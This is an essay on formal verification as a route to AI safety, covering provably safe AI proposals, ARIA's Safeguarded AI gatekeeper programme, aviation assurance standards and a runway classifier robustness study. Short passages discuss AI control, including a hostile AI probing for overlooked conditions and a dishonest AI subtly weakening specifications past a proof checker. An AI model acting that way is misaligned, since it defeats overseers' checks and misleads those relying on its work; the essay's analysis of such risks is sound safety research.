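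How hard a specification is to write does not depend on whether the system is physical. The rule that a drone must stay below 120 metres takes one line of logic, but nobody knows how to write "never tell a lie" in logic, even though it concerns only words.

### Modelling the world

Critics doubt that any model of the physical world can be accurate enough for a proof of safety. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check part of the digital design that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proofs didn't cover the landing itself, which also depended on dust, a parachute and rocket engines. No drone or DNA synthesiser on sale today comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone. The lack of such proofs counts against the plan, though less than it did when every proof took years of expert work.

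In one of several replies, Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory brought the rate below 0.4%. This is good evidence for modelling, but the engineers relied on estimates and safety margins instead of proofs. A hostile AI, unlike a bridge, might also search for conditions its designers forgot.

They also point out that a guarantee can take the model's own errors into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second:

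| Period | Steps | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

These are lower limits, since many errors in a model do no damage. But even if a model is right 999,999 times out of a million, the guarantee is very weak after a month. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Repeating the verification helps only if people also correct the model, because thirty one-day guarantees of 91.7% multiply to the same 7.5%. The value of ε is also estimated from observation rather than proved, and an attacker will look for situations where the model is wrong.

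They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models of the world must therefore be possible. However, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, whether or not they lead to a proof.

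*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This is probably a minor problem, since physicists know the laws that govern drones and computer chips extremely well. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone.

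All these objections apply to claims about the physical world. They have little force against a theorem about how a program responds to its inputs, because proving such a theorem requires almost no model of anything outside the program.

### Finding a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro treat verification as a search problem. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking a proof is easy. One checker for the Metamath system is only 300 lines of Python. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, and an AI can do the rest.

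The largest neural networks are far beyond what today's verifiers can handle. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for safety, but it allows proofs about particular systems designed to be verified.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose keeping neural networks out of the final system. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that an automated tool extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers, wrote it in Python, and used the verifier Dafny to prove that it works for all numbers. The talk calls this a toy example. Programmers already knew how to add, and nobody has done the same for everything a large language model can do.

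Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the easier option of checking each output instead of the network. If an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid, the verifier needs a proof about that schedule, not about the billions of weights that produced it. The AI can then remain a black box, like the untrusted controller in the Simplex architecture. This works for outputs with a definite meaning, such as schedules or programs, but less well for advice, whose effects depend on what people do with it.

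Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that theirs is the only path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This inference is correct in principle for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description, though the proof may not have been found or may be too long to store. The inference fails for the physical world because no description of it is complete. An incomplete description of a laboratory may allow accidents that could not happen in the real one, just as Imandra allowed an undefined currency service to return −5. In that case, the absence of a proof shows only that the description is too weak to rule them out.

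### Running the verified system

Even a correct proof about software assumes that the hardware works. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of data can change the data in the next row, so a program can alter data it has no permission to change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a subtler attack, in which a manufacturer's chip contains a hidden component that slowly charges up as a program repeats a rare instruction, then gives the attacker control.

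Their solution is "provably compliant hardware", which would run only programs that carry a proof. It would have sensors for conditions such as temperature, electric fields and movement, and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. They would like a proof that it detects every physically possible attack. Such a proof would need a model of the chip and of everything an attacker could do to it, so the difficulties of modelling the world apply here too. This objection applies to every proof about a running program, but it matters much more for a chip in an attacker's hands than for one in a locked building.

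A proof about one AI also does not restrain another. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, noting that the weights of a powerful Meta model leaked within a week of their release to academics. They therefore propose a global standard under which all powerful hardware would run only certified programs. Governments and chip makers would have to agree to this standard.

### A server, a drone and a pathogen

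**Access to a server.** Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. One version would be:

**for every sequence of messages, if the server opens a session for an account, the messages include valid credentials for that account**

The proof needs no model of the people sending the messages, because it covers everything they could send. There is also evidence that such proofs help in practice. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme document, describes a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used formally verified software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

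The specification first fails when someone steals a password. The server lets the thief in, and the theorem is still true, because having valid credentials is not the same as being allowed in. Someone who guesses a password also gets in, so a more careful specification would limit the probability of a correct guess. These gaps are narrow, and security engineers know them well.

**A drone inside a fence.** The specification is again short:

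**at every moment, the drone's position is inside the fence**

Suppose the drone needs 10 metres to stop and may travel another 5 before it reacts. If its satellite receiver can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the drone has to start braking when the measured distance to the fence falls to 18 metres. A theorem prover could show that a drone following this rule never crosses the fence in still air.

The world model is the first part to fail. An attacker with a radio transmitter can send false satellite signals. If these signals shift the drone's measured position by 30 metres, the drone will already be 12 metres outside the fence when it begins to brake. A strong gust or a broken motor could also carry it across the fence.

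Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors. If two sensors each fail independently once in a thousand flights, both fail on the same flight once in a million. But an attacker can interfere with both at once, which makes the failures dependent. The remaining guarantee is useful, but it must include the limits on wind, sensor error and interference.

The instruction "Do not help design a pathogen" can't be formally verified, even with a world model, because nobody can define "help" precisely. The same page from a microbiology textbook may help a vaccine researcher, a student and a terrorist.

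One way forward is to specify something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues count building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy tasks. The specification is that the machine rejects every order containing a sequence from a fixed list, and proving this is quite feasible. However, the list does not cover previously unseen pathogens, the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

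Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would accept a sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a limit. This requires a model that predicts disease from molecular structure. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may speed up biology more than that comparison suggests, but current simulations fall far short of what the system would need. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified bacterium. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years.

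The model would also have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. That works for a drone, whose designers can assume that a person nearby might run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. It works badly for a chatbot, because no answer is provably harmless if readers might do anything with it, and designers who rule out some of those actions have to justify doing so.

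The system could refuse everything it cannot prove harmless, but it would then refuse most useful research too. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer safeguards at several stages, with laboratories, DNA synthesisers and drones each requiring a proof before acting. This makes sense because an attacker would have to get past all of them. For a new pathogen, however, the checks at the laboratory and the synthesiser would both depend on knowing what it does to people, which is not yet known.

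### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI was about to transform theorem proving. The computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups show that they were right. Proof search is now the strongest part of their plan, though it was once one of the easiest to doubt.

For the server, this removes most of the human work. People proved seL4 correct with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort", and AI agents can now do much of that kind of work. For the drone, an AI can prove that the braking rule is safe under the stated limits, but someone still has to measure the receiver's error. For the pathogen, an AI has no statement to prove.

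Better provers help less with large neural networks than with ordinary code. They find short proofs faster, but some true properties of a network may have no short proof. Even for tiny transformers, small irregularities in the weights weakened the bounds researchers could prove.

AI can help indirectly with the other premises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, so that people can choose between them. It can also help verify chip designs. Neither use is a way to find out what people should want or how a virus behaves. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit very carefully. Better AI also helps attackers find false assumptions.

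### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", a process in which AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification, people audit both, and another AI searches for a proof that a controller keeps risk below a set limit. Only a controller with a checked proof goes into use.

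The 2024 plan was to show this could work in at least one area, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, with a system that outperformed existing ones. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments to use the most powerful AI only inside such gatekeepers. In his simplified model, countries might keep to an agreement to do so if the whole process took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

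The work began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, lists 22 projects that together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on both Vehicle and Imandra's neural network library, is a leader of one of them. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams across the UK were starting work on applications.

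The plan then changed twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency cancelled an £18 million project to train AI systems for the gatekeeper. General-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. He would also probably have rejected every applicant.

ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems such as grids and moved the money towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said AI progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

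| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | build them for controlling physical systems | continues, with more money and a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | train AI systems to use the tools | cancelled |
| Applications | put a gatekeeper into real use, for example in a power grid | first-round projects run to completion; new money goes to cybersecurity |

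One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built a library of mathematical models of those chains, and is now testing systems with companies. The programme's original goal was a controller in everyday use with a guaranteed limit on its risk, and ARIA has not announced one. ARIA dropped the next stage of that work before it could succeed or fail, so the change of direction is not evidence that such a guarantee is impossible.

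The programme has, in effect, moved from problems like the drone to problems like the server. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on software that contains AI agents and on code used on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. These goals are valuable and would protect society from attacks that use AI, but they would not prove that an advanced AI is itself safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

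Ammann also acknowledges that the programme depends on AI systems being reasonably reliable. A dishonest AI could subtly weaken a specification, and a proof checker would not detect the change. Each cybersecurity team therefore has to state its assumptions and the kinds of attack it considered, and ARIA has a separate team try to break into the result. If that team breaks into a system with a valid proof, it will have found something that the specification or the assumptions left out.

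## Proof as evidence for certifiers and regulators

Regulators must decide whether a whole system is acceptably safe, and a proof supports only some of the claims behind that decision. An assurance case sets out all of these claims in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a proof, tests or a written record can support each of them.

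### A small assurance case

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a camera system that warns pilots about people, vehicles and other aircraft while they taxi. The broad claim is that the system is acceptably safe as an aid to pilots in daylight, on dry taxiways, at up to 20 knots. It could rest on these narrower claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A warning 60 metres before an obstacle gives pilots room to stop. | proof, using measured braking rates and reaction times |
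| Whenever the network reports an obstacle, the system warns the pilots. | proof about hand-written code |
| A change in brightness does not change the network's answer. | proof, one picture at a time |
| The network recognises obstacles often enough. | tests on labelled pictures |
| Those pictures resemble what the camera will record in service. | records of how the manufacturer collected the data |
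| The aircraft runs the same network that the manufacturer verified. | version records and tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Pilots switch the system off at night and in snow. | operating limits and training |

If pilots react within 3 seconds and the aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 31 metres before it starts to brake and 26 while braking. A prover can confirm that 60 metres is always enough under those limits, but only measurements can support the limits. If a wet taxiway halved the braking rate, the aircraft would need about 84 metres, so the case also depends on the restriction to dry taxiways.

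None of the proofs helps if the network fails to detect a person, because the code only has to warn pilots about obstacles that the network reports.

A proof can establish more of the argument for a component's safety when the component's inputs are a few meaningful numbers. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Both results concern behaviour that matters to a pilot, whereas a theorem about pixels must be combined with several further claims to support a conclusion about collisions.

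Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position from wing-camera images, is just as easy to state. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline. This is a good top claim, but supporting it requires evidence about the camera, the steering program and the aircraft as well as the network.

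A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, builds assurance arguments for a neural runway alignment system from three "Overarching Properties". Intent means the written requirements capture what people want, correctness means the system meets them, and innocuity means anything else the system does is harmless. Formal proof mainly supports correctness. The report concludes that the approach has a strong foundation but needs further work before it is suitable for systems at every level of risk.

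### What a study of a runway classifier proved

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from the Hebrew University and Airbus, provide evidence for the claim about brightness. They studied a prototype network with about 8,000 ReLUs that sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and no object. The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

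They then used Marabou to check whether changes in brightness, contrast or noise could alter a correct answer. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A contrast change stretches or shrinks each pixel's difference from an average value. Noise can change each pixel separately.

| Largest change | Pictures | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
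|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise results exclude 48 correctly labelled pictures because each took longer to analyse than the 80-hour limit. A single query could take up to 6.25 hours. To save time, the researchers skipped queries whose answers followed from other results. For example, a proof for a brightness change of 0.3 also covers 0.2, and a counterexample at 0.2 also counts at 0.3. This settled 59% of the brightness and noise queries without running Marabou, leaving 13,231 to run.

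Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Changing the brightness by 0.05 is one way of changing every pixel by up to 0.05, so a network can never be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size. The verifier has to handle 1,024 unknown numbers for noise but only one for brightness, which also helps explain why so many noise queries remained unsettled.

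The definition of brightness also leaves out the upper limit on pixel values in real cameras. Adding 0.5 to a pixel at 0.8 gives 1.3, but a camera would record 1, which is plain white. An overexposed photograph can therefore fall outside the set that the proof covers. Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products and, according to the study, is developing more robust ones.

### When a proof can replace a test

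The code that issues warnings is ordinary software, for which aviation already has detailed rules. The standard DO-178C sorts airborne software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

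Suppose a horn should sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Three tests are enough for level A coverage: 400 feet with the gear up, 400 feet with the gear down, and 600 feet with the gear up. A program with the threshold wrongly set at 550 feet passes all three. DO-178C also calls for tests near boundaries, which would probably catch this mistake. An attempted proof would certainly catch it by producing a counterexample, such as 520 feet with the gear up.

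DO-333, a supplement from 2011, allows developers to use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The method has to be sound, its notation needs an exact meaning, and the developers must justify every assumption. Because a proof does not run any code, they cannot measure its structural coverage. They have to show instead that:

- the proofs cover each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is complete;
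- data in the program does not flow where nobody intended;
- the program contains no unexplained code.

Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, because a proof about source code does not cover the compiler or the chip. DO-333 gives developers credit for a proof, which makes the effort easier to justify, but it does not require formal methods. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs when it developed the A380.

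A regulator also needs a reason to trust the prover. Under a companion standard, DO-330, developers have to qualify a tool if they rely on its output instead of checking the result themselves. NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* describes a two-year project in which researchers assessed soundness problems in three categories of formal tools, simulated the qualification of two real tool sets, and examined how to reduce the risk when one tool passes its results to another. That risk would arise in the crosswind proof, which uses Vehicle, Marabou and Imandra together.

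### What aviation asks of neural networks

Cofer explains why the usual checks do not carry over to neural networks. Full structural coverage is too easy to reach. In the two-input network from the robustness example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give z₂ opposite signs, and z₁ is never negative, so two tests cover every reachable branch. Developers are also supposed to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they cannot trace a particular weight's value of 0.37 to one.

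The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which requires developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Developers also need evidence of how the trained network behaves on inputs it wasn't trained on. Cofer divides this behaviour into generalisation (new inputs within the expected conditions), stability (small changes to an input) and robustness (inputs near the edge of the expected conditions). Elboher and colleagues use "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability, so a certifier who sees only the word "robust" can't tell which property someone proved.

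EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tested whether formal methods could supply such evidence in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings so that ground maintenance crews know when to replace them. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, alongside statistical methods for assessing data quality. It also says that the tools need further development before they suit larger networks, and it recommends no particular tool.

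To "assess" a property can mean checking it for only some inputs, as Kirov, Rollini and colleagues at Collins did in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023). They wanted properties such as stability and monotonicity to hold for all inputs, but to make verification practical, they checked each property only around the points in their test data. They used abstract interpretation to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. A bearing that wears in an unfamiliar way may produce inputs outside the regions they checked. Kirov and colleagues call the local properties representative of the global ones, but leave detailed evidence for this to future work.

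In May 2022, before the ForMuLA report came out, EASA launched a separate research project on data, generalisation and robustness, whose examples include the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. EASA says the findings feed into its rules for AI, which are still at an early stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and stopped taking comments in March 2026, but had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

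The industry's own standard is late too. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ARP6983/ED-324. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with supporting material to follow in mid-2027.

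According to the slides, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It also excludes any function above level C, meaning any whose failure could be worse than "major". Cofer suggested in 2023 that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be used even for level A functions, if its developers justified the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematics or extremely dense testing. The draft standard would not allow this even with a complete proof, which makes proofs less valuable to developers. The limit is cautious but understandable, since nobody has much experience with these networks in service.

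### Trading rules and "sufficient testing"

Imandra's founders wanted financial regulators to copy aviation. In a letter to the SEC in November 2015, Aesthetic Integration (2015), as the company was then called, complained that many financial rules demand "sufficient testing" but that no financial regulator had defined it precisely. It also argued that English prose is the wrong format for describing an algorithm that a regulator has to analyse. The letter made three proposals:

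- Trading venues should file their rules in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, such as IML.
- Venues should run this model on each day's trading data and report any difference from the live system to the SEC.
- The SEC should use formal verification to look for unlawful behaviour in the filed designs.

The company said that modelling UBS's filing had taken less than a week, and estimated that someone who knew an exchange's design could model it within a month. That is a modest amount of work for an exchange, but both figures come from the firm selling the tool and exclude the time needed to keep the model up to date.

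The letter to the SEC overstated the precedent from aviation by saying that the FAA "requires precise levels of system testing and formal verification". DO-178C sets precise levels of testing but makes formal verification optional. A financial regulator could therefore follow aviation's example by defining how much testing is enough and letting firms offer proofs in place of some of it.

The SEC adopted neither idea. In June 2016 it approved the application that had prompted the letter, which came from the trading venue IEX. In 2018 it began to require dark pools to file a much more detailed public form, ATS-N. Imandra lists a response to the proposal for this form among its public comments. The form answers part of the complaint about disclosure, but operators still describe their matching rules in prose, which no program can run against trading data.

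Imandra also commented on Regulation Automated Trading, a 2015 proposal by the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. The proposal would have set out how firms must develop and test their trading programs. The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 and instead adopted three short principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, but largely let the exchanges choose how.

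European rules that have applied since 2018 are more specific. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it. Each year, it must also check that its systems can handle twice their highest message volume from the previous six months. The regulation also requires that an algorithm not behave in an unintended way, but it does not specify how much testing would establish this.

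In the United States, the SEC's Regulation SCI requires exchanges to test their systems regularly, including under heavy load. It likewise leaves the extent of most tests to the exchanges' own "reasonably designed" policies. The circular ranking in the model of UBS's dark pool takes only three orders to produce, so a load test would be unlikely to expose it. Neither set of rules has an equivalent of DO-333, so a firm that proves a property of its software still has to run the same tests.

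### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state their systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suitably protected against attacks such as manipulated inputs. The article sets no numerical thresholds and does not mention formal proof.

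The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not algorithmic trading. A lender could use a monotonicity theorem to show that borrowing more never improves a customer's risk score. The theorem might support a claim about robustness, but it would not be evidence of accuracy.

An amendment passed in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For aircraft, the Act's requirements take effect through aviation law instead. EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the same chapter of the Act.

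Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has recognised such a standard, regulators presume that a company which follows it meets the corresponding duties. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but following it does not create this presumption unless the EU recognises it. Outsiders cannot easily tell what role proofs will have in the European standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written.

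### What a verification claim should disclose

A buyer who reads that a taxiing aid is "formally verified" may reasonably conclude that it is safe. "Tested" is just as vague, but most people know that tests can miss things, whereas a proof sounds final. An assurance case makes this misunderstanding less likely because it presents the proof alongside all the claims the proof doesn't support, which marketing material and short summaries rarely do.

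The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* offers a sensible standard, which is that a verification result should give potential users enough information to judge whether the model suits their purpose. For the brightness result on the runway classifier, that would include:

| What to disclose | Runway classifier |
|---|---|
| Property | a correct label stays the same when every pixel gets lighter or darker by the same amount, up to 0.5 |
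| Model | a prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, for grey pictures 32 pixels square |
| Assumptions | something else has found the object and centred the picture on it, and no pixel reaches the camera's limit |
| Tool and version | Marabou; the study cites the paper on version 2.0 but gives no exact build |
| Arithmetic | not stated |
| Certificate | none; the researchers hope to use Marabou's proof-producing version in future |
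| Result | 958 proofs, 139 counterexamples, 48 pictures with no final result |
| Left out | 197 pictures that the network mislabelled, most other kinds of change, and the rest of the aircraft |

The exact version matters because verifiers have had bugs that produced false proofs, and a user who knows the version can check whether a later correction affects the result. The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP already encourages reporting it. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, most entries include the exact version of their code, along with the hardware and any commercial software it needs. Information about arithmetic is less consistent. The entry for α,β-CROWN lists 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while several others don't specify a number format.

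The network needs a version too, preferably in the form of a fingerprint of its file, and so do a trading venue's rules.

Percentages need a stated total. The 958 proofs cover 87% of the pictures in the brightness analysis, 84% of those the network labelled correctly, and 71% of the whole test set. All three figures are accurate, but someone deciding whether to rely on the network needs the last one. A manufacturer with room for only one sentence could write, "On 71% of our test pictures, the network gives the right answer and provably keeps it when the brightness changes, but it misreads 15% at their original brightness."
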